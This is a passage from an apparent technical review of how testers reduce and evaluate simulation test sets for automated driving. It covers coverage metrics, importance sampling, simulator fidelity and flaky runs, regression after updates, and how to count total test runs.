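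Yang and colleagues prove convergence on the assumption that the stand-ins together identify every situation that is critical for the vehicle under test, and they recommend choosing a diverse set. But these stand-ins are formulas for accelerating and braking that receive the exact gaps and speeds, so they can't reproduce a failure to detect a motorcycle. Adding more of them wouldn't help the sampler find such failures.

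### Keeping a share of ordinary traffic

Some test runs can be drawn from ordinary traffic in case the surrogate models miss failures. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw each run from ordinary traffic with a fixed probability ε. The other runs start from situations in which a neural network predicts a failure. The network learns first from a surrogate model and then from the test results.

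Each possible failure then has at least ε times its natural probability of appearing, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.2, the largest weight is 5, compared with 100 for the neglected motorcycle.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated games and a walking robot, not on vehicles, and measured how well the network learned to predict failures. In one game, its average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.127 without ordinary runs, 0.156 with 20% ordinary runs and 0.149 with 50%. Without ordinary runs, the network relied too much on its own predictions and explored too little. The experiments concern finding failures and don't show how many runs a crash-rate estimate would take.

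That can be worked out for the worst case. Suppose the network misses failures that account for a fraction f of the true crash rate. These failures turn up only in the ordinary runs, each with a weight of 1/ε, and the variance they add means that the method can't reduce the number of runs by more than a factor of

ε / f

With ε = 0.2, a network that misses a tenth of the crash rate can reduce the number of runs by at most a factor of 2, and one that misses a hundredth can reduce it by at most a factor of 20. For a 2,000-fold reduction, the network could miss no more than one ten-thousandth. A tester might accept an estimate that is 1% too low and skip the ordinary runs, but would first have to know that the missed crashes make up only 1% of the total.

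## What a reduced test set covers

Testers measure coverage to show how much their tests leave out. A coverage figure is the share of a defined set that the tests have reached, so it means little unless the reader knows what the set contains. The same few hundred tests of another vehicle cutting in might reach every kind of vehicle and weather on a list, 1% of the possible parameter values, and an unknown share of the situations in which the software fails.

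*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) explains, drawing on earlier work about robots, that a coverage measure should give a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The distance driven and the number of scenarios simulated don't qualify because neither has an upper limit, and the number of failures found doesn't qualify because nobody knows the total. Sorokin and colleagues could measure how much of the failure region NSGA-II missed only because they had run a full grid first.

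### Parameter volume

For a single logical scenario, the set can be the box of all its parameter values. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, define the volume V of this box as the product of the ranges of the continuous parameters, times the number of combinations of the discrete ones, such as day or night. Coverage is then

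coverage = volume verified as safe / V

A test is a single point and has no volume. The tester therefore has to decide how far from the tested values its result still holds. With a tolerance of wᵢ on either side in parameter i, one test covers

V₀ = 2w₁ · 2w₂ · … · 2w_N

and full coverage takes V/V₀ evenly spaced tests, rounded up.

The four parameters of the simple cut-in have ranges of 20 km/h, 30 km/h, 45 metres and 1.5 metres per second. With tolerances of ±1 km/h for both speeds, ±1 metre for the gap and ±0.05 metres per second for the sideways speed, full coverage takes 50,625 tests. A set of 300 passing tests covers at most 0.6% of the parameter space. Doubling every tolerance raises this to 9.5% with no further tests. Zhao and colleagues call it optimistic to assume that researchers will agree on how much of the space each test should count as covering.

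Volume also counts a gap of 48 metres as much as one of 8 metres, regardless of how dangerous each is or how often it occurs in traffic. The box may also contain cut-ins that no driver could survive. Zhao and colleagues point out that testers must confirm that these cases are infeasible before leaving them out.

### Scenario categories and the operational design domain

Parameter volume works for one logical scenario at a time, but developers have to test for everything in the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which they designed the system. De Gelder and colleagues describe the ODD through tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane", and sort driving into categories, such as cut-ins. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, the coverage is

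coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over all pairs of a tag and a category. The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted of each pair. Extra examples of a common pair can't make up for a missing one, because each pair counts at most n times.

De Gelder and colleagues applied this to HighD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. Treating each vehicle in turn as the automated car, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. All 18 tags occurred at least ten times in every category, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. Coverage fell for much higher values of n because some tags were rare in some categories. For example, a neighbouring vehicle moved to the right during only 12 of the 2,156 lane changes with a vehicle behind.

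The 18 tags describe the types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres of other vehicles. None of them concerns rain, darkness or roadworks, so even a score of 100% doesn't measure coverage of those parts of an ODD. A lower score doesn't always indicate a gap, though. De Gelder and colleagues note that cut-ins are unlikely on a single-lane road, so even extensive recording will yield few examples. The ODD may also differ from the conditions the car meets in service, and they leave measuring that difference to future research.

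A test set can cover every pair of features and still miss larger combinations. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, count whole combinations. They arrange features in a tree, so that "lane change" appears only under "multi-lane road", and define each feature with a logical formula. For instance, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recording. Each permitted combination of features is a scenario class, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number possible. In their introductory example, a car at a junction either turns left or goes straight on, with or without oncoming traffic, and with or without a pedestrian crossing. That makes eight classes, and a single recording covers one of them, or 12.5%.

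They then analysed 113,767 segments that they had cut from 1,104 hours of simulated driving. The table shows how coverage of the same segments depended on the features included in the analysis.

| Features | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

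The features for roads and signs reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments. With all features included, 3,702 classes were still unseen after 113,767 segments. Some of these may be impossible, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of real combinations. But more driving of the same kind would fill the gaps slowly. In the analysis of roads and other road users, 15 classes accounted for three quarters of the segments, and the other 160 observed classes shared the rest. The researchers also listed pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a stop sign and heavy traffic. This list is more useful to an engineer than the coverage percentage because it shows what to test next.

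### Two measures applied to the same tests

Suppose a cut-in varies in road surface (dry or wet), light (day or night), vehicle (car or motorcycle) and gap (5 to 50 metres). One developer runs eight tests, one for each combination of road, light and vehicle, all with a gap of 20 metres. Another runs nine tests with a car on a dry road by day, at gaps from 7.5 to 47.5 metres in steps of 5 metres. The table applies four measures, with a tolerance of 2.5 metres for the gap.

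| Measure | Eight tests at one gap | Nine tests at different gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of road, light and vehicle | 100% | 12.5% |
| Tags, n = 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Tags, n = 10 | 40% | 45% |
| Parameter volume | 11.1% | 12.5% |

The eight tests are better by the top two measures and worse by the bottom two. Which set is more useful depends on the fault. Only the eight tests would reveal that the software fails to detect motorcycles at night, and only the nine tests would reveal that it brakes too late whenever the gap is below 10 metres.

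### Recorded driving data

Coverage can also refer to the recordings from which developers derive their scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues measure the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario. In the HighD data this was about 75%, although the tag-based coverage of the same data was 100%. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was nearby or none fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. So would replacing all ten with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", but those two categories would be useless for testing. Coverage in time is evidence of completeness only if the categories are specific. This coverage also rises if the program that extracts the scenarios labels too many moments by mistake.

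They also measured the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. This was 100% for vehicles in the same lane up to 10 metres ahead, but fell substantially when they included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. Vehicles two lanes away do not play a main part in any of the ten categories.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* compares simulated traffic with real traffic. It represents each moment as a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record who follows, drives beside or approaches whom. A program searches each graph for 18 patterns researchers defined by hand, such as a cut-in at an intersection. The patterns accounted for 62% of the nodes, and the remaining road users fitted none of them.

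The researchers compared 17,000 recordings from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset from six American cities, with 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA. A vehicle ahead left its lane at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. That 0.3% is about six scenes, so a measure that requires only one example would count the pattern as covered. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. Even where both datasets contained a pattern, the simulated vehicles rarely drove at some speeds that were common in the real data.

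The framework also includes a neural network that turns each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A tester can look for regions with many real scenes and no simulated ones, without defining any patterns. But the network is trained to place a scene near copies of itself that have slightly different speeds and distances and some edges removed. Those small differences may determine whether a car brakes in time, so neighboring scenes can have different outcomes.

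### Requirements

A developer can instead count how many safety requirements the tests have checked. Tahir and Alexander's *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 papers published up to August 2019. Twelve measured coverage of requirements, eight measured coverage of predefined scenarios, and six measured coverage of the situations a vehicle could face. Almost half did not state explicitly that they were using a coverage criterion, so the reviewers had to infer it.

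Requirements coverage ensures that no requirement is left untested, but it is easy to satisfy. One drive past a traffic light, a pedestrian, a parked car and another vehicle can check all six requirements that Ul Haq and colleagues used for MORLOT. Coverage is then 100%, and "avoid pedestrians" counts as tested after an encounter with one pedestrian.

### Why there is no accepted threshold

Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for the coverage that a test set should reach and found no specific values. De Gelder and colleagues also leave the choice of values to future work, and note that suitable values may depend on the tags, the categories and n. The percentages above suggest why, since the simulated drives of Schallau and colleagues would have passed or failed a 90% requirement depending on which features the tester had included.

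A threshold would be easier to justify if coverage meant the share of traffic, by frequency, that resembles a tested case. Let this share be c, and suppose that the software never fails in the covered part and fails with probability q in the rest. The failure rate is then

(1 − c) · q

To keep the probability of meeting an uncovered case and failing in it to at most one in a million, a developer who knows nothing about the uncovered cases has to assume that the software fails in all of them (q = 1). Coverage c must then be at least 99.9999%. If there is evidence that the software fails in at most one in 1,000 uncovered cases, 99.9% is enough. The required coverage therefore depends on how the software behaves in untested cases, which coverage doesn't measure.

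### Scenarios that nobody has listed

An unlisted scenario is missing from the tests and from the set that defines 100%, so it doesn't lower the coverage. Developers can only look for it in traffic. If a type of scenario makes up a share p of all situations, the probability that it is absent from n independent observations is

(1 − p)^n

For a type that occurs once in 10,000 situations, this is 37% after 10,000 observations and 5% after 30,000.

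There may be many unlisted types of situation. If 200 of them each occur once in 10,000 situations, about 10 will still be missing after 30,000 observations. A 95% chance of seeing all 200 requires about 83,000 observations.

In practice nobody knows how many types there are, but the number seen exactly once can be used to estimate the probability that the next observation is of an unseen type. A standard estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that number divided by n. In the example, about 30 of the 200 types would have appeared exactly once after 30,000 observations, which gives 0.1%, matching the true share of the 10 missing types.

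Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues developed a method for this problem in *Did we test all scenarios for automated and autonomous driving systems?* (2019). As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, the method calculates the probability that a scenario type with a given frequency has not yet appeared in a set of driving data. A developer can use this probability to decide whether to record more data. The result applies only to types above some frequency, because no finite amount of data can rule out rarer ones.

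Betschinske and colleagues report that even unlimited recording may not reach full coverage if the strategy for collecting data is inadequate. For example, a fleet that drives only by day will never record a motorcycle cutting in at dusk. For that fleet p is zero, so the probability of missing the motorcycle stays at 100% however large n becomes, just as an importance sampler misses a crash type that it never produces. With a large n, the calculation would still give a probability of almost 100% that a type with a frequency of one in 10,000 had appeared.

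Observations from the same drive aren't independent either. Suppose a dangerous kind of cut-in occurs only in fog, and one day in 100 is foggy. A fleet that records 30,000 cut-ins in 30 days has a 74% chance of seeing no fog at all. Even when a fleet records a new kind of cut-in, someone has to recognise it, which they can't do if it differs from known ones only in the type of vehicle and the recordings omit that detail.

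### Between the tested points

Even within a listed scenario, every coverage figure relies on an inference from tested values to the values around them. The inference is sound if the outcome changes smoothly enough. Let g(x) be the smallest gap between the vehicles during a run with parameter value x, and suppose that g changes by at most K metres for each unit of x. If a test at x₀ ends with g(x₀) metres to spare, then no case closer to x₀ than

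g(x₀) / K

can end in a collision. With K = 0.5 and 2 metres to spare, one test at a starting gap of 20 metres would cover every gap between 16 and 24 metres.

To use this, a developer needs to know K, and K has to hold for the driving software as well as for the physics. The software may decide to wait when the other car is 41 metres away but go when it is 42 metres away, which can change the smallest gap by many metres at once. Betschinske and colleagues cite a survey of scenario-based testing that found no method for ensuring that outcomes change smoothly.

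*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* provides a detailed example. The researchers tested eight autopilots in situations where the automated car has to give way. Another car approaches the point where the two paths meet, from a distance x_a and at the speed limit v, while a stationary vehicle stands a distance x_f beyond that point. The automated car can go first safely if

T ≤ x_a / v and B ≤ x_f

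where T is the time it needs to reach the meeting point and B is the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose it starts from rest 10 metres away and takes 3 seconds, arriving at 6.7 metres per second. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the hardest case that still allows it to go has the other car 42 metres away and the stationary vehicle 3.7 metres beyond the meeting point.

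Any case with greater distances is easier, because every way of driving that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in that one. The paper calls an autopilot rational if passing a harder case implies passing all the easier ones. For a rational autopilot, a few tests near the limit could replace the rest of the grid.

Five of the eight autopilots failed easier cases after passing harder ones. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. The other four were end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions, and they did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in at least one type of situation. The remaining three autopilots didn't show this fault but had others. For instance, Autoware never completed a lane change. Failures were far more frequent near the limit, where software switches from waiting to going. TransFuser failed there in 71.5% of its tests at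 intersections with yield signs.

A change that should make no difference can also alter the decision. LMDrive, one of the end-to-end systems, merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the meeting point. When the researchers added a second car behind it, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both. Waiting is safe, but a tester who had seen the original run would have predicted that LMDrive would merge first again.

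### What a passed test has to show

The same paper uses these results to argue more broadly that much current testing can't support the conclusions people draw from it. A test can mislead because it is impossible to pass, as when an adversary causes an unavoidable crash. For example, a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles.

A test can also be impossible to fail. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the meeting point at the same time. They can then collide only if their starting distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the difference is larger, software that ignored the other car would still pass. If the automated car starts 50 metres away and the tester spreads the other car's starting distance evenly from 0 to 200 metres, such software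 would pass nine tests in ten. Those tests add to the coverage but provide no evidence that the software can avoid a collision. The paper therefore recommends tests that the car would fail if it didn't change its speed.

A count of failures can also overstate how many different problems a test set finds. DoppelTest, another test generator, produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of those accidents were distinct, and the others differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

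Many coverage measures also depend on the assumption that a passed manoeuvre covers every state along the way. If a car brakes from 20 metres per second and stops in time, a tester may assume that it would also stop in time in a new test that started from its speed and position halfway through. The paper calls software with this property determinate. Software that bases its decisions on the preceding seconds may lack this property, because a new test starts without that history.

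The paper concludes that current autopilots don't allow strong enough guarantees about essential properties, and that developers should design for rationality and determinacy from the start. The results are good evidence against assuming that software will pass easy cases because it passed hard ones, but weaker evidence that testing is inadequate, because faults this common are easy to find. If software fails 4% of the easier cases, 75 random ones have a 95% chance of revealing a failure. Mature software is harder to check. If it fails one easier case in 100,000, checking that it is rational takes about 300,000 random runs, which cancels most of the reduction in tests.

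### Formal certification

Formal methods prove a statement about all points, so they don't need to infer what happens between tested ones. Zhao and colleagues consider reachability analysis the most suitable of these methods for vehicles. It uses equations for how the car moves to calculate every state the car could be in at each later moment. If no position the car could occupy overlaps with one that another road user could occupy at the same time, no collision is possible within the period analysed.

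A simple case needs only school physics. Suppose a car begins to brake no more than 0.5 seconds after an obstacle appears, and slows by at least 6 metres per second squared. From a speed of v it stops within

0.5v + v²/12

metres. At 15 metres per second this is 26.3 metres. The proof covers every starting speed up to 15 metres per second and every distance above 26.3 metres, which is infinitely many concrete scenarios and no runs.

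However, the proof holds only if its assumptions do. On a wet road where the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 35.6 metres to stop. If its sensors miss the obstacle, the 0.5-second limit doesn't hold either. Zhao and colleagues say that coverage would ideally be 100%, but only of the simulated world, and only if the model is correct, the safety requirement is translated faithfully into mathematics and the controller fully complies with it. They propose measuring the share of the claimed scenarios in which the requirement holds, but how to calculate this share remains an open problem.

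Assumptions about other road users are especially hard to choose. If the analysis allows every other driver to try to hit the car, Zhao and colleagues expect a collision every few seconds in dense traffic, so the proof fails for any software. If it assumes that everyone obeys the rules, the proof succeeds but doesn't cover drivers who break them. The method also requires at least partial knowledge of the software's decision rules. When those are completely unknown, Zhao and colleagues resort to search methods such as evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation, which again leave gaps between tested points.

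### What 300 passes say about the other cases

Suppose a developer reduces the 9,765,625 cut-ins in the grid to 300, and the software passes them all. What this shows about the untested cases depends on how the developer chose the 300.

| Basis of the choice | What the passes support | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the grid | Fewer than 1% of the grid cases fail, with 95% confidence | The draws are independent |
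| Random draw from traffic | The software fails in fewer than 1% of cut-ins on the road, with 95% confidence | The exposure distribution is right |
| Covering array of strength t | No combination of t listed values causes a failure by itself | The fault appears whenever the combination does |
| One case per cluster | The other members of each cluster would pass | The software behaves alike throughout the cluster |
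| Likely failures from earlier versions | The cases most likely to fail now pass | The update hasn't moved the faults elsewhere |
| Even spacing | Cases within the tolerance of a tested one would pass | The outcome changes smoothly |
| Guided search | This search found no failure in 300 runs | None, but it gives no failure rate |

Even with the random draw from the grid, about 97,000 cases could still fail. Importance sampling needs some crashes to produce a useful estimate, so 300 passes would give a crash rate of zero with no meaningful margin of error. With enough crashes, its estimate applies to untested cases, under the conditions described earlier.

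A developer who used any of the other methods can add a random sample, as with regression tests. Adding 300 random cut-ins from traffic doubles the total to 600 and gives a bound of 1%. A bound of one in a million would still require the 3 million random runs calculated earlier.

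## Whether results hold outside the simulator and for new software

Even a bound from random sampling applies only to one version of the software in one simulator. A cut-in that ends in a simulated crash may be harmless on the road, and tests that work well for one version of the software may miss faults in a later one.

### What a simulator models

Developers can save computing time by simplifying how a simulator models the sensors, the car's response to steering and braking, or the other road users. For example, a simple simulator may give the software the true positions of obstacles instead of generating camera images.

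In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios in simple and detailed simulators. They tested the driving software Autoware Mini in the detailed simulator CARLA, which generates laser-scanner readings and computes the forces on the car, and in a simple one that supplies true positions and treats the car as if it had two wheels. They tested the motion planner FrenetiX in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad. A test took 1.8 to 4 times as long in the detailed simulators.

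The simple and detailed simulators gave the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% of those for FrenetiX. But almost all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators. Only 6.5% to 25% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the system and the direction of the comparison. According to the paper, the simple simulators missed failures more often than they produced false ones, but the rates it gives imply the opposite.

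### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Suppose that software fails in one of every 10,000 cases on the road, and that the simulator reproduces these failures but also shows a false failure in one of every 1,000 cases. The simulator gives the right result 99.9% of the time, yet about ten of every eleven failures it shows are false. A guided search can make this worse because variations of a false crash also score well, so the algorithm keeps them and may spend most of its runs on them.

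Simulator errors can also hide real failures. If the simulator gives the software the true positions of other road users, no search can find a crash caused by the software failing to detect a motorcycle.

Sorokin and colleagues gave each search method the same amount of time and counted only the failures that occurred in the detailed simulator. The table shows averages over six searches.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
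|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 failures in 663 tests | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

The simpler simulators allowed many more tests but led to far fewer confirmed failures. SimFusion uses both simple and detailed simulators. A classifier predicts from the scenario's parameters whether the two simulators would agree, and SimFusion uses the simpler one only if the classifier predicts agreement with enough confidence. This took 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulators than searching with those alone.

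However, some cases that passed in the less detailed simulators failed in the detailed one. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of these passes, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding failures, but its passes are weak evidence of safety.

The classifier also needs training data from paired runs, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spreading those hours over six searches raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, it rises to about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for searching only in the detailed simulator. SimFusion's times also exclude the reruns that confirmed its failures.

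### Searching in several simulators at once

Another approach is to run every test in two simulators during the search, as MultiSim does in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025). The paper tests three neural networks that keep a car in its lane (DAVE-2, ViT and TCP). Each test is a road with different bends, and the car fails if it strays more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. The search favours roads that differ from earlier ones and make the car stray far in both simulators, with similar results in each.

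The study used three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, in pairs. To check a failure, the researchers ran the same road five times in the simulator the search had not used and counted the failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

The best pair of simulators depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the checked failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about a quarter for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. The researchers suggest that the simulators in the first pair differ most in how the car moves and those in the second in how the road looks, so each pair reveals different weaknesses.

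On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator. An existing method that searches each simulator separately and then exchanges the tests reached 65%. These averages may not cover all three networks, because *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same figures from tests of DAVE-2 alone.

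The percentages also favour MultiSim because a failure found by searching in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a failure found by MultiSim had to recur in only one more. Comparing the number of valid failures is fairer. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as searching in the best pair of simulators. The clearest gain was for TCP, where searching in BeamNG and Udacity together found more than searching in either alone.

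MultiSim needs two runs for every test and five more for each failure it checks. A search in one simulator needs one run for every test and ten for each failure it checks. Across all the methods compared, the searches took about 1,395 hours and the checks took more than 25. For DAVE-2, MultiSim used 35% to 56% of its time budget before it found its first valid failure, compared with 22% to 26% for one simulator. For TCP, MultiSim used less, at 31% to 41% compared with 59% to 80% for one simulator.

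Sorokin and colleagues also added a classifier that skips roads on which the simulators would probably disagree. This raised the average number of valid failures for TCP from 4.1 to 8.3 but made little difference for the other two networks. Skipping such roads could also discard real failures, since one simulator may be right and another wrong. Even when the simulators agree, their results may not hold on real roads. All three showed an asphalt road in sunny weather, so none could reveal a failure that happens only in rain.

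### The same test with different results

A simulator can also give different results when it runs the same test again. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the driving system TransFuser++, and the results varied in 96 of them (44%). In MetaDrive, another simulator, with a simpler driving system, they varied in only 3 of 1,000. A scenario counted as varying if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs, so fewer than 96 of the CARLA scenarios may have switched between pass and fail.

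In one CARLA cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes accelerated past the automated car before moving into its lane, causing a severe collision. In other runs, it stayed further back, and the automated car recovered after a lighter impact. Osikowicz and colleagues traced most of the variation between runs to how CARLA sets up the scene. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sensor observations.

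Driving simulators often use game engines, which do many calculations in parallel and not always in the same order. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that road users in repeated CARLA runs could be up to 59 centimetres from their average position. The variation was acceptably small only if the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

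The driving software can cause variation too. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, took 658 collisions that eight test generators had produced with the Apollo driving software and reran each one nine times. Each round of reruns reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 of the 658 (72%) recurred every time. Apollo's planning module gives the same output for the same input, but its input varies because the other modules send it messages at slightly different times in each run.

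*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a lower rate of inconsistent results, at 1% to 5% of tests. The researchers discarded those tests. Discarding them makes a dataset easier to use but may also remove situations that the software barely handles.

### What repeat runs cost

In one Apollo scenario, the car collided in 4 of 20 runs. If the true probability of a collision is 20%, there is an 80% chance that a single run won't produce one, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

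This can cancel a claimed reduction. If n selected cases replace N, and each selected case needs r runs, the reduction factor is

N / (n · r)

Schütt and colleagues reduced about 400 runs to 32 cases. Running each case 14 times would take 448 runs, more than running the original set once. The original cases would need repeats too, so the ratio between the two sets needn't change, but the time saved in practice would be much smaller than the number of cases suggests. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, 32 runs take 7 hours and 448 take 97. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) therefore investigate whether machine learning can identify inconsistent tests with fewer reruns.

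Repeating only the failures takes far fewer runs. If a search takes 200 runs to find a failure, ten repeats add 5%. But these repeats don't show which of the passing cases would fail on another run. A scenario that fails 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, so MultiSim's rule for confirming failures would often reject it.

Repeating runs is especially important after a guided search, because the search keeps the runs with the worst scores. If scores vary randomly, some of those runs scored badly by chance, and the same cases will tend to look safer when rerun.

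Random sampling can estimate an average failure rate without repeating cases, because each new case also samples the simulator's own variation. The failure-free formula still holds if the runs are independent. However, the estimate includes failures caused only by the simulator's inconsistency.

### Comparing a simulator with the road

Engineers can validate a simulator part by part. To check the vehicle model, they give a real car and the simulated one the same steering and braking commands and compare their paths. If the simulated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the real car at only 5.5, then from 15 metres per second the real car needs 20.5 metres to stop instead of 18.8, so it would collide in a test that the simulated car passes with one metre to spare.

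Engineers can compare simulated sensor readings with real ones of the same scene. Sorokin and colleagues cite a study by Wagner and colleagues that recreated real drives in a simulator. The results differed from the original drives, mainly because of offsets in the sensor model.

Engineers can compare how other road users behave in the simulator with traffic recordings. The study that compared CARLA with American cities found that vehicles left their lane at intersections far less often in CARLA, so a test set drawn from that simulated traffic would contain too few of these situations.

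A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep up to date with data from real vehicles and roads. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes how to build one. The data arrive at different rates, so the system first aligns them in time. Otherwise it might combine a car's present position with a traffic light's earlier colour. Liu acknowledges that the accuracy of the models still limits the method's usefulness.

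A simulator that is accurate in ordinary driving may be inaccurate in the cases a search selects. In the MultiSim study, the classifier predicted disagreement between simulators mainly for roads between those the car handled and those where it failed. Searches often lead to this border region, so validation should include cases from it.

The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests on a track. If engineers pick 20 simulated failures at random and all 20 recur on the track, they can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the simulated failures are real. They also have to repeat some passes, because confirming failures doesn't reveal any that the simulator missed. If 59 randomly chosen simulated passes are all repeated successfully on the track, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulated passes are wrong.

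A track test confirms only the parts of the setup that are real. In the Michigan tests the other vehicles were virtual, so the tests didn't check whether the car's sensors would have detected real ones. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings are not yet accurate enough for simulation to replace road testing completely.

### After an update or a sensor change

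A test set chosen by searching for failures reflects the weaknesses of the software version that was searched. Suppose 270 of the 300 cut-ins in a set are concentrated around one fault and the other 30 are chosen at random. The developers fix that fault, but the update introduces another elsewhere that affects 1% of cut-ins. The 30 random cases have a 26% chance of triggering the new fault at least once, compared with 95% for 300 random cases. A perfect score on the old set would show that the old fault is gone, but would be only weak evidence that the update introduced no new ones.

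How much testing must be repeated depends on what changed. If only the software is new, developers can test it on sensor data recorded on earlier drives. Betschinske and colleagues note that this makes a new road test unnecessary if the replay method is valid. If the sensors change, the complete vehicle needs another full road test, because a sensor's resolution and mounting position affect what the software detects. The vibration of a different vehicle can also alter the measurements. A company announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of the method.

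Replay works well for checking whether new software detects a pedestrian or would brake without reason. But recorded traffic can't react to the new version, so developers also have to rerun the scenario in a simulator. After a sensor change, they need to revalidate the simulator's sensor model before relying on those runs.

DeFT offers a narrower check for updates to the planning module. It reconstructs the exact inputs that led to a faulty plan and gives them to the module again. With the original software, this reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions, including those that didn't recur in every simulation. If an updated planner no longer produces the faulty plan from the same inputs, Huai and colleagues take this as evidence that it would avoid that collision. But the test measures only how far the new plan is from the old one. The new plan could also be dangerous, so developers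 still need to simulate the whole scenario.

There is little direct evidence on whether critical scenarios remain critical for other software. The traffic that Feng and colleagues trained also worked for a second simulated vehicle, but the sampler that Yang and colleagues built around a cautious driver failed for a less cautious one. Both studies concern crash rates and use simulated drivers that know the exact positions of other vehicles, so they don't show whether a fixed set of failures would transfer to software with different sensors. The competition for regression test selection tools didn't test this either, because it didn't involve a new software version.

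A developer can measure transfer by running the new version on the old critical set and on a random sample of scenarios. If the new version fails in 30% of the old set and only 1% of the random sample, the old set is still useful for finding failures, though the 1% is the better estimate of how often the new version fails.

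## Which test counts are reported and which are missing

Whether a small test set saves work depends on how many runs it took to produce and check it. Publications differ in which of these runs they count. Some report the number of final tests, some the hours of computing, and others only a percentage or a speed-up.

### What a full count contains

Suppose a developer replaces a grid of 10,000 cut-in tests with 100 runs against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. Those 100 final runs are only part of the testing, so a claimed 99% reduction would leave out the rest. The table includes the other parts, using invented numbers.

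| Part of the count | Runs | Running total | Reduction from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final evaluation | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| Training the adversary | 3,000 | 3,100 | 69% |
| Earlier training attempts, to choose the reward and settings | 2,000 | 5,100 | 49% |
| Four repeats of each final case | 400 | 5,500 | 45% |
| Invalid runs | 200 | 5,700 | 43% |

If E is the number of final runs, T the number used for training and guidance, R the repeats, I the invalid runs and B the number of runs that the alternative would take, then

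reduction = 1 − (E + T + R + I) / B

The developer has to count B in the same way. If each case in the grid also needs five runs, B is 50,000 and the reduction is 89%. But if 1,000 random runs would have revealed the same faults, the adversary needed nearly six times as many runs as random testing.

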